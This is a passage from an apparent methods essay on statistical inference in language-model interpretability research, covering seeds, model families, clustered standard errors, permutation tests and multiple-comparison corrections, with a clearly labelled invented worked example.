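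0.05 × √(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.063

If exam scores rise in a straight line with calories, none of these changes affects how many percentage points a student gains per 100 calories. That figure would be easier to compare between studies than the correlations.

Probes raise the same difficulty. Activations averaged over a whole response are less noisy than those from a single token, so Bogdan suggests that moderate accuracy from a single token or sentence may be more impressive than the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole response. The paired d of 0.502 in the first-step study also depends on averaging. Each prompt's reading is an average over only a few pairs of answers, and adding more pairs would probably reduce the noise and raise d, even if the effect of the code's framing on the model stayed the same.

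## One model or many: what random seeds and model families add

Standard errors describe variation between samples, but someone who has measured every attention head in a model can object that they did not take a sample. If all 1,024 heads in LLaMA-2 7B are measured and its retrieval heads have higher average utility than the rest, that difference is a fact about the model, and there is no sampling error for a clustering correction to adjust.

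Social scientists have the same argument about countries. *Much ado about p* notes that the world has only about 195 of them and argues that if a study covers nearly all, statistical inference "makes little sense". The standard formula supports this. When a researcher draws n items at random from a population of N, the standard error of the mean is

SE = (σ/√n) · √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Measuring half of the 1,024 heads makes this about 29% smaller than the usual σ/√n, and measuring all of them makes it zero.

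### Where the objection holds and where it fails

*What's more general than a whole population?* (Alexander, 2015) compares two kinds of complete data. In a presidential election with 100% turnout, nobody needs a margin of error for the winner's share, because the votes cast decide the result. A national cancer registry may also include every case, but researchers who publish a confidence interval for the share of patients who are women must be generalizing to other people, such as future patients. Of the 13 medical studies Alexander reviewed that reported p-values or confidence intervals for whole populations, only two discussed who else the results might apply to.

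When a claim is only about particular heads on particular prompts, the average over them has no sampling error, as with the 294 weekday interventions. A permutation test of the heads' labels is still meaningful, but its p-value doesn't predict what new data would look like.

Most claims in interpretability papers are more like the cancer registry case. The researcher has measured every head, but on only a sample of prompts, and all the heads process the same sample. An unusual sample can therefore shift all 1,024 scores together, and averaging over the heads does not remove the shift.

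*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of a network are statistical estimates, even though researchers can inspect every part of it. In one demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. Some components of its activations still correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. Many of these correlations would probably disappear with 300 new sentences.

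So the independent unit depends on how far the claim extends:

| Claim | Independent unit | What would make the estimate more precise |
|---|---|---|
| This head on these prompts | None needed | Nothing, unless the measurement itself is random |
| This model on new prompts | Prompt, or group of related prompts | More prompts |
| This architecture, retrained on the same data | Training run | More runs with different random seeds |
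| Language models in general | Separately developed model family | More families |

### Nouns, verbs and GPT-4

Psychologists faced the problem in the second row of the table long before language models existed. In 1973, Herbert Clark named a common error in experiments with words the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy." *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman.

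In a hypothetical task, people perform equally well on average across all English nouns and all English verbs. One experimenter expects them to do better with nouns, and another expects them to do better with verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. The first happens to pick easy nouns and the second easy verbs, so both find a significant difference in the direction they expected. Each result is correct for the words tested, but neither is good evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

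Testing more people makes this worse. Suppose the times people take to recognise individual words vary with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. Twenty random nouns and twenty random verbs will then differ by about 16 milliseconds (50 × √(2/20)) through the choice of words alone. If the difference between nouns and verbs also varies between people, with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, the standard error with 100 people is 6 milliseconds. A test that treats people as the only source of variation will find a significant difference about half the time with 100 people, and about 80% of the time with 1,000. Forster and Dickinson used simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* to show that ignoring the variation among words or among people can make false positives at least ten times as common as intended.

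In this terminology, a fixed effect is a factor whose chosen values are the only ones the claim covers, and a random effect is a factor whose values represent a larger population. The fallacy is to analyse the words as a fixed effect and then make a claim about words in general.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in claims about what GPT-4 could do. They gave it simple tasks with exact answers, such as counting, sorting and multiplying, and collected about 37,000 responses, usually 500 per condition. For the counting task, they made random lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how many times "mango" appeared. They then changed details that should not matter, replacing the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", making 70% of the items "mango" instead of 50%, or putting the list before the question.

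| List length | Original | Different words | 70% "mango" | List before question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

The statistical problem remains even though GPT-4 is now obsolete and the accuracies are only of historical interest. For the original version with 20 items, the usual 95% interval is 48.2% plus or minus 4.4 points. If we treat the four versions as a random sample of ways to pose the task, the interval around their average of 46.2% is plus or minus 35 points. That figure is rough, because there are only four versions and the researchers chose them deliberately. But running 50,000 trials of the original version would narrow the first interval to plus or minus 0.4 points and barely affect the second.

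The tiny p-values in the paper are open to the same criticism. At 20 items, p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the difference between the two list positions shows that these two prompts give different results. But the claim that putting the list first helps in general is about many prompts and models. On lists of 15 items, the same change raised GPT-4's accuracy from 61.2% to 88.6% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 61.8% to 55.6%.

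### Training the same model again

A thousand varied prompts can support a claim about how one model behaves, but they can't show how it would behave if its developers trained it again. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models. Versions of the same size usually had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. The agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two models would agree on a quarter of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, including the original, were outliers whose training error had suddenly spiked.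 A researcher with only one of those runs could not have known that it was unusual.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used these models to test which findings about attention heads survive retraining. He chose one of the simplest types, heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

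where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that token i gives to the token before it. Trott measured every head on sentences from ten English stories, at 16 points during training. He used nine seeds for each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes 36 models. The analysis ran on a laptop.

In all four model sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply at around step 1,000 of training, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance in these scores and placed the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000. In larger models, the scores tended to rise earlier and faster and to reach a higher peak.

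The position of the heads was much less consistent. The smallest model has six layers, and its previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A study of one seed would have found them in a single layer, and every additional story would have confirmed that result. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, so there is no reason to expect head 2 to do the same job after retraining.

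Trott also reports that the curves for two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once at a similar time will be strongly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The range of starting steps is better evidence, but early in training the models were saved mostly at steps that are powers of two, so a difference in timing much smaller than a factor of two would be hard to see.

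### Why the training run is the unit

Suppose a researcher trains R models that differ only in their seed and tests each on the same P prompts. Averaging over all the heads gives one score for each model on each prompt. If σ²(run) is the variance between training runs, σ²(prompt) is the variance between prompts and σ²(rest) is the remaining variance, then

Var(overall mean) = σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(rest)/(R·P)

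A claim about one existing model does not cover other runs, so the first term drops out. The term stays for a claim about what training produces, and adding prompts does not reduce it. With standard deviations of 0.1 between runs, 0.2 between prompts and 0.2 for the rest, one model and 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.014 for that model and 0.10 for the architecture. With 40,000 prompts, the first standard error falls to 0.0014 and the second stays at 0.10. A researcher who has only one run cannot estimate σ²(run), so the second standard error is unknown.

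Nine runs are a large improvement over one, but they don't rule out exceptions. If all nine seeds of one model size develop a previous-token head, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that would do so extends down to 66%.

Some of Trott's own tests have more observations than independent units. To find out what makes two models develop alike, he compared all 630 pairs of the 36 models. Each model appears in 35 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the published p-values below 0.001 are probably too small. Any claim about the effect of size relies on only four sizes, which also differ in depth and width. Nine seeds per size show convincingly that these four designs differ, but they are weaker evidence about size in general.

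Retraining can also change how much usable data a study has. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) retrained a detector with three new seeds, and only one reproduced the original result by the preset criteria. In the original run, 196 of 600 candidate cases qualified for the analysis, compared with 64 to 73 in the new runs. For two of the new seeds, one of the planned tests had too few cases to be informative, so they did not contradict the original finding, but they do suggest that the original run was unusual.

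### What should carry over to another model

Before testing whether a finding generalises, a researcher has to decide what would count as the same finding in another model. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence. Heads in two models may perform the same function, develop at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of the space of possible weights. He considers only the match in function necessary. His own study measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so it provides evidence about timing and position but not function.

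One objection is that interpretability need not generalise. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe needs to understand that chatbot, so seeds do not matter. Trott accepts the logic but argues that the field mostly aims for general findings, and that understanding models would be much harder if each one had to be studied from scratch. Another objection is that most developers release only one training run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) shows a partial solution. It analysed attention heads mainly in one Pythia model with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million, then repeated the procedure on all nine seeds of the smaller model.

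### Seventeen models and one set of brain recordings

Even many runs of one architecture share a single design and dataset. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) went further by comparing human brain activity with attention heads from 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters.

People and models completed sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The sequences followed eight abstract patterns, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the two patterns differed in electrical recordings from the front of people's heads and in the output of each attention head. An attention head's brain score is the rank correlation between the two sets of 28 differences. Its concept score measures how well its outputs group sequences with the same pattern, regardless of the words or question format.

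In Llama-3.1-70B, the first model they studied, the two scores had a correlation of 0.23 across heads. The model has 5,120 heads, so a standard test that counted each one would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶². The other models gave different answers:

| Models | Number | Correlation between brain score and concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, including one retrained by DeepSeek | 8 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
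| Qwen2.5, base versions | 4 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned versions | 4 | −0.21 to −0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | −0.05 |

The sign was the same in all eight Llama models, but in Qwen it depended on whether the model had been tuned. A test across the heads of one Llama model could not have revealed this, however small its p-value, and neither could a study of all eight.

In Qwen, the correlation changed sign after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, and it was lower after tuning at all four sizes. But the tuned Llama models still had positive correlations. Since the sign changed in only one of the two families, these results don't establish that instruction tuning generally reverses the relationship.

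A more stable result was that a head's brain score barely predicted how much the head contributed to the correct answer. The correlation was between −0.02 and 0.08 in all 17 models. This consistency suggests that the result does not depend on the choice of model. But every model was compared with the same recordings, so an error in the average human response would affect the brain scores for all 17, and adding models would not correct it.

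### Related models are not independent draws

Pinier and colleagues warn that their 17 models are not independent samples of model families. A tuned model starts from the weights of its base model. Models of different sizes from one developer usually share much of their training data and design, and some models are trained on the outputs of others.

The choice of what to count as one unit can greatly change a test's result. The same study found that heads which attend to the one unrepeated symbol in a sequence tend to attend where people look, and this correlation was positive in all 17 models. A sign test that treats the models as independent, with positive and negative correlations equally likely, gives p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Counting each size of Llama and Qwen once, plus Phi-4, leaves eight units and p = 0.008. Counting each family once leaves three units and p = 0.25.

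The best number depends on how similar the members of a family are. If two models from the same family have a correlation of ρ and models from different families have none, the effective sample size for an average over groups of eight, eight and one is

17² / (17 + 112ρ)

because there are 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 ordered pairs of different models within a family. At ρ = 0.5, the 17 models count as about four. By the same reasoning, the eight Gemini variants in the sycophancy audit are one family, and the four models in the retrieval-head study include two from Meta.

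Researchers can sometimes detect these relationships. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B and grouped them into six sets, each descended from a separately trained model. It also confirmed from the weights that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2. *LLM DNA* (2025) used similarities in models' behavior to build a family tree that generally matched the models' known history.

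Linguists face the same problem when comparing languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own average removes only part of the dependence, because some languages within a family are more closely related than others. Linguists increasingly use family trees to estimate how similar two languages should be. Language models fit a tree less neatly. DeepSeek's version of Llama, for example, started from Meta's weights but was trained on text generated by another DeepSeek model.

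Models with separate lineages are not necessarily independent either. Different companies may train their models on many of the same web pages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that a measure of how differently models generate text helped predict which ones fail together, even after accounting for a measure of lineage.

Even if model families are fully independent, a two-sided sign test on six of them gives a p-value below 0.05 only when all six agree, and a test on five cannot reach that threshold. As Trott notes, existing models are also not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. A claim about language models in general therefore also depends on a judgement that future models will resemble current ones.

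## How to analyse and report nested measurements

The following study and its numbers are invented. A researcher suspects that a chatbot refuses a harmful request when its attention heads focus on the words that name the harmful act. She writes 20 templates (sentence frames with a gap) and fills each with 25 acts, never using an act twice, which makes 500 prompts. Ten templates make the request directly and ten wrap it in a short story. For each prompt, she records whether the model refuses and how much of the final token's attention each of the model's 1,024 heads gives to the four tokens that name the act, which produces 512,000 attention values.

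The model refuses 200 prompts. The act receives 7.9% of the attention on those, and 6.4% on the 300 prompts that the model answers. The p-value for this link depends on what she counts:

| Analysis | Units | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 512,000 | 1.5 | 0.029 | about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ |
| One average per prompt | 500 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Prompts clustered by template | 20 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
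| Differences within templates | 16 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.022 |

### The claim and its unit

She wants to claim that this model's heads attend more to the act on prompts it refuses than on similar prompts it answers. The claim covers only this model, so she doesn't need to test others. It also covers new ways of phrasing a request, and prompts from one template share nearly all their wording. The independent unit is therefore the template, by the reasoning in the earlier table of claims and units.

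It helps to write down the unit of analysis before running any test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* defines its unit once, in an appendix, so readers can check each test in the paper against that definition.

### From 512,000 values to 500

The model refuses or answers a whole prompt, so all 1,024 values from a prompt carry the same label. The researcher averages them:

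āₚ = (1/1,024) · Σ aₕₚ, summed over the heads h

Every head contributes to every prompt, so the difference stays at 1.5 points. Some heads attend to the act far more than others, but this variation cancels because the same heads appear on both sides of the comparison. The prompt averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, which gives a standard error of 2 × √(1/200 + 1/300) = 0.18.

The variance is now 41 times larger than in the test on every value. Values from the same prompt have an intraclass correlation of only 0.039, but with 1,024 values per prompt, this gives a design effect of 1 + 1,023 × 0.039 ≈ 41.

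Averaging works well when the claim is about the average. It fails if some heads attend more to the act on refused prompts and others less, because the changes cancel out.

Before testing anything further, she plots the 500 averages with a different colour for each style. The points form two clouds:

| Style | Prompts refused | Attention when refused | Attention when answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
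| Direct | 150 of 250 | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.6 |
| Story | 50 of 250 | 5.8% | 5.6% | 0.2 |
| Pooled | 200 of 500 | 7.9% | 6.4% | 1.5 |

The model refuses direct requests more often, and its heads also attend more to the act in them. If refusal made no difference to attention within either style, the refused prompts would still average 0.75 × 8.0 + 0.25 × 5.6 = 7.4%, compared with 6.4% for the answered ones. The mix of styles therefore accounts for about 1.0 of the 1.5 points.

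### Standard errors for clustered prompts

Cluster-robust standard errors correct the uncertainty of the pooled difference without requiring a model of how prompts in a template resemble one another. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, set out the general matrix formula. For a regression of attention on refusal it reduces to

SE² = c · Σ_g (Σ xᵢeᵢ)² / (Σ xᵢ²)²

The inner sum in the numerator runs over the prompts in template g, and the sum in the denominator runs over all prompts. To get xᵢ, code each refused prompt as 1 and each answered prompt as 0, then subtract the average of these values. The residual eᵢ is the part of the prompt's attention that the regression doesn't explain. With G templates and N prompts, c = G(N − 1) / [(G − 1)(N − 2)]. Miller's formula for the standard error of an evaluation's mean score is a special case of this one, apart from the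 factor c, and related prompts raise the standard error in the same way.

In the invented study, the intraclass correlation by template is 0.7 for attention and 0.3 for refusal. The design effect is roughly 1 + 24 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 6, so the standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.45. The p-value comes from a t distribution with G − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom.

These standard errors can be much too small when there are few clusters, or when a few clusters dominate. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the rule of thumb that 50 clusters are enough, because 20 are enough in favourable cases and even 200 are too few in unfavourable ones. In simulations they describe, where one cluster holds half the data, a test at the 5% level gives false positives almost half the time, even with 201 clusters. The standard error can also be too small by a factor of five or more when a condition occurs in only one cluster,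 as it would if a single template produced all the refusals.

A safer version, the cluster jackknife, leaves out one template at a time and recalculates the difference D:

SE² = ((G − 1)/G) · Σ_g (D without template g − D)²

It also produces 20 estimates that the researcher can print, which shows at once if the result depends on a single template.

The cluster bootstrap draws 20 templates at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts from each, recalculates the difference and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method is easy to explain and works for almost any statistic, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters. For an average over 16 clusters, the interval is about 11% narrower than the correct one based on the t distribution, and for five clusters it is about 37% narrower. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large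 language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) therefore treats the bootstrap as a check on other methods.

For regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using the wild cluster bootstrap in almost every case. It fits the regression with the effect fixed at zero, then creates new datasets by multiplying all the residuals in each cluster by the same random sign, +1 or −1. It calculates the t statistic for each new dataset and compares the original t statistic with these values. It works much better when clusters differ in size because every simulated dataset keeps the original clusters. But it tends to miss real effects when the condition occurs in very few clusters.

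If the researcher had used the same 25 acts in every template, two prompts could also be related because they share an act. Two-way clustering accounts for this by adding the variance calculated with templates as clusters to the variance calculated with acts as clusters, then subtracting the part counted twice.

All these methods leave the estimate at 1.5 points. They would give a trustworthy interval for a difference that mostly reflects the two styles.

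### Differences within templates

To remove the effect of style, she compares refused and answered prompts within each template. The model refused every prompt from two direct templates and none from two story templates, so those four cannot contribute. The other 16 give these differences, in percentage points:

- Direct: 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3
- Story: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2, −0.5, −0.6

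Their average is d̄ = 0.35 and their standard deviation is s = 0.55. The test is an ordinary t-test on 16 numbers:

t = √16 · d̄ / s = 2.56

With 15 degrees of freedom, p is 0.022 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.64 points. Within a template, attention averages have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If they are normally distributed, a refused prompt has higher attention than an answered prompt from the same template about 59% of the time.

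MacKinnon and colleagues describe this approach, which estimates the effect separately in each cluster and tests the average, and credit it to Ibragimov and Müller. It lets the effect differ between templates. Its theory assumes large clusters with limited dependence inside them, and 25 prompts is a small cluster. The approach also narrows the claim slightly, to templates that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

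The same calculation for each style gives 0.55 for direct requests (0.11 to 0.99) and 0.15 for stories (−0.28 to 0.58). The two estimates differ by 0.40, with a p-value of about 0.15, so we can't conclude that the styles differ or that the link exists only for direct requests.

### Which labels could have been swapped?

A permutation test requires a shuffle that would not change the distribution of the data if the null hypothesis were true. Shuffling the 512,000 labels individually fails this requirement because it would label the same prompt as refused for some heads and answered for others.

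Shuffling the refusal labels among the 25 prompts of each template is valid for the same reason as the within-layer test for retrieval heads. It would give a p-value of about 0.003 here. That result applies only to new prompts from these 16 templates, because every shuffle keeps the same templates.

To test a claim about other templates, she can flip the signs of the 16 templates' differences, as in the first-step study of misalignment. This assumes that the differences would be spread symmetrically around zero if attention had no link with refusal. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of signs, few enough to check them all. Of these, 1,714 give an average at least as far from zero as 0.35, so p = 1,714 / 65,536 = 0.026.

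Brain-imaging researchers have developed this idea for complicated designs. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes shuffling within blocks of related observations from exchanging whole blocks. *Multi-level block permutation* extends this approach to blocks inside other blocks. The paper reports that the method controls false positives even when observations are strongly related, but has somewhat less power because it allows fewer shuffles.

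A p-value of 0.026 is weak support for a study whose data are so easy to collect. Paul Bogdan advises interpretability researchers who get a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect more data and aim for 0.001. He points out that when studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, nearly three quarters of their significant p-values should be below 0.01. If the average and spread stayed the same, about 32 usable templates would bring p down to 0.001. She should write the new templates before looking at any more results, and also report their results separately.

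### Simple averages or multilevel models

A multilevel model can analyse all 512,000 values at once without pretending that they are independent. For head h and prompt p from template t,

aₕₚ = μ + (β + bₕ + cₜ) · refusedₚ + Hₕ + Tₜ + Pₚ + εₕₚ

H, T and P are random shifts for the head, template and prompt. The terms bₕ and cₜ let the link with refusal vary between heads and between templates, and β is the average link. Heads and prompts are crossed because every head processes every prompt, but prompts are nested in templates.

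Bogdan recommends averaging and simple tests for most interpretability work because many readers have never heard of multilevel models. Lin notes that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent for balanced data.

The case for a multilevel model is stronger when the averages differ in precision. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points among prompts, a template with 12 refusals out of 25 gives a difference with a standard error of 0.44. A template with a single refusal gives one with a standard error of 1.12. A simple average counts them equally, whereas a model that allows the effect to vary gives each template a weight of about

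w = 1 / (s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error of that template's difference and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between templates. If τ is zero, the template with one refusal gets about 15% of the other's weight. If τ is large, the weights are nearly equal. In the invented study the refusals are spread fairly evenly, and weighting only changes the estimate from 0.35 to 0.37.

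Averaging can also go wrong when not every head is measured on every prompt. If a researcher recorded all the heads on direct prompts but only those in later layers on stories, the prompt averages would mix differences between heads with differences between prompts. A statistical model with a separate term for each head can separate the two, as long as enough heads are recorded on both kinds of prompt.

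Leaving cₜ out of the multilevel model assumes that the link is equally strong in every template, and makes the standard error too small if it isn't. The model also needs to include style and each template's refusal rate. Otherwise, β partly reflects differences between templates, which is the problem she has just removed. Lin suggests at least 20 clusters for stable variance estimates, and treats results from fewer than five as essentially descriptive. For this study, the 16 differences make a better main analysis because readers can check them by hand, and the multilevel model belongs in an appendix.

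### Testing every head

The researcher may also want to know which heads are involved. If she tests all 1,024 at the 5% level and none has any link with refusal, she should expect about 51 significant results.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It is valid even when the tests are related, as they are for heads. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m and accepts the first k results. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results are false, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways.

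With 1,024 heads, Holm's first threshold is 0.000049. The smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give with 16 templates is 2/65,536, or 0.000031, so a head can pass only if all 16 of its differences have the same sign. With 15 templates, no head could pass, however strong its link with refusal.

Using random shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. The smallest p-value from 9,999 shuffles is 1/10,000, and multiplying it by 1,024 to correct for the 1,024 heads gives 0.10. The researcher would need at least 20,479 shuffles for any head to reach 0.05. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that some software leaves the real data out of the count and returns p-values of exactly zero. These stay at zero after any correction. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that counting the real data makes the p-value exact when the random shuffles all differ from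 one another and from the original arrangement.

The *evalci* library applies Holm's method to every pair of models in a comparison, including pairs the researcher does not plan to mention. Its paper reanalyses the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, because Holm's method raises any adjusted p-value that would otherwise be lower than that of a pair with a smaller raw p-value. The five significant gaps all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 × 1/10,000, so it probably reflects the number of shuffles. The paper had only overall scores, and a paired test on individual questions might have separated more of the models.

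Lin recommends choosing one or a few main tests in advance and applying Holm's method to them. Lin suggests using Benjamini–Hochberg for a fixed set of exploratory tests, and reporting intervals without claims of significance for open-ended exploration. In the invented study, the average over heads would be the main test and the 1,024 separate tests would be exploratory.

A researcher who has picked out some heads should measure their effect on new prompts, since the prompts used to choose them will tend to exaggerate it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), for example, fixes its set of heads first, then divides the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups that don't overlap. One group supplies the average activations that replace each head's output, and the other is used to measure the effect.

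### Problems that remain after clustering

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. Clustered standard errors and corrections for multiple tests address only the first, estimation error, which includes variation between samples and between training runs.

The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. For example, a change in average attention would poorly describe a model in which ten heads react strongly and the rest do not react.

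The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the paper's example, components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so three circuits (A alone, B alone, or both) reproduce the model's output perfectly. A million more inputs would not help to choose between them, but forcing each component to 1 when the input is 0 would. Forcing A to 1 changes the output, which rules out the circuit with only B, and forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A.

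The fourth error is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. The invented study would make this error if it concluded that attention to the act causes refusals. Testing that conclusion would require changing the attention and seeing whether the model still refuses.

A correct standard error is also little use if the result is compared with the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating the whole analysis on versions of the network with random weights. The p-value is the share of networks, counting the real one, that score at least as well as the real one. In one experiment, linear probes on every layer of BERT, a small language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies.

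Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, already gave an R² of about 0.45. After they passed through randomised layers, R² was still about 0.38. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones, so training had added something. But a comparison with guessing would have attributed to the layers much information that was already in the embeddings. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, however large the gap.

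This baseline would have exposed the problem with the pooled result in the invented study. Heads with random weights spread their attention almost evenly. If direct prompts average 50 tokens and stories average 71, the four tokens that name the act would receive about 8.0% of the attention in direct prompts and 5.6% in stories. A random network would therefore reproduce the 1.0-point gap that comes from the mix of styles, but it would show almost no difference within templates, where all the prompts have similar lengths.

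### Are some effects too large to need statistics?

A p-value would add very little to the finding that switching off OLMo-2's retrieval heads reduced its accuracy to zero. Many interpretability researchers look for effects this large and can reasonably argue that a result which needs a careful test is too weak to matter.

The argument works when the effect is large compared with the variation between independent units. If all 16 differences in the invented study had been between 20 and 30 points, listing them would be enough. But a large effect across thousands of rows can still come from one template. Reporting the number of templates and the result for each would reveal this, as would a t-test. Large effects can also come from a bad baseline or leaked data, as with the probes that beat chance on BERT or the earlier probe that scored nearly 1.0 because of duplicate activations. So a large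 effect may remove the need for a p-value, but readers still need the counts, the separate results and the baseline.

### What to report

A short table can hold most of what a reader needs to judge a result. For the invented study it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and unit | This model, new templates; the unit is the template |
| Counts at every level | 1 model, 2 styles, 20 templates (16 with both outcomes), 500 prompts (400 in those 16), 1,024 heads, 512,000 values |
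| Effect size | 0.35 points, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.64, from differences within templates |
| Results by regime | Direct 0.55 (0.11 to 0.99); story 0.15 (−0.28 to 0.58) |
| Null hypothesis | Each template's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative |
| p and its resolution | 0.026; smallest possible value 0.00003 |
| Other tests | 1,024 heads tested separately, as exploration |

*evalci* can produce several of these entries, including cluster-bootstrap intervals and sign-flip tests, from a table with one row per item. For the sign-flip test, she would supply the template averages, because the test would otherwise treat each prompt as independent.

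Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, report a nested experiment in much this way. They studied the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. In that circuit, Name Mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. Researchers usually patch one head at a time. Kadu and colleagues asked whether a Name Mover's effect stays the same when an S-Inhibition head changes too. They measured

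T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Y is the model's preference for the correct name, in logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities). The letters u and v stand for replacement outputs of the S-Inhibition head and the Name Mover, and 0 means a head keeps its normal output. If the effects of the two replacements add up, T is zero.

After an exploratory run on three prompts, they registered their criteria and collected new data from 24 prompts, three from each of eight templates. They measured T 256 times for each of the 281 usable combinations of prompt and head pair, which gave about 72,000 values. They reduced these to one typical size per template and published all eight. The registered criteria required at least seven of the eight to be below 0.10 logits, and at least seven below 1% of the range of the Name Mover's effect. All eight met both criteria, with values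 from 0.007 to 0.018 logits and from 0.52% to 0.88% of the range. They gave no p-value for templates in general, because the eight were the complete set they had chosen to evaluate.

A test against zero would have been misleading here. T was more than ten times the numerical noise in all 281 combinations, so the effects do not add up exactly. It is more useful to know whether the departure is small, which is what the size criteria test. The 0.10-logit limit was a weak test because it was over ten times the typical value in the exploratory run. The limit of 1% of the range was stricter, but that range was about 6.5 times the Name Mover's typical effect in the same run, so the limit equals about 6.5% of a typical effect.

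The registered plan also included a comparison with control heads. Kadu and colleagues left that comparison unresolved because T was too close to the numerical noise to measure reliably in most control combinations. Because the plan required every criterion to pass, they still describe the overall result as exploratory.
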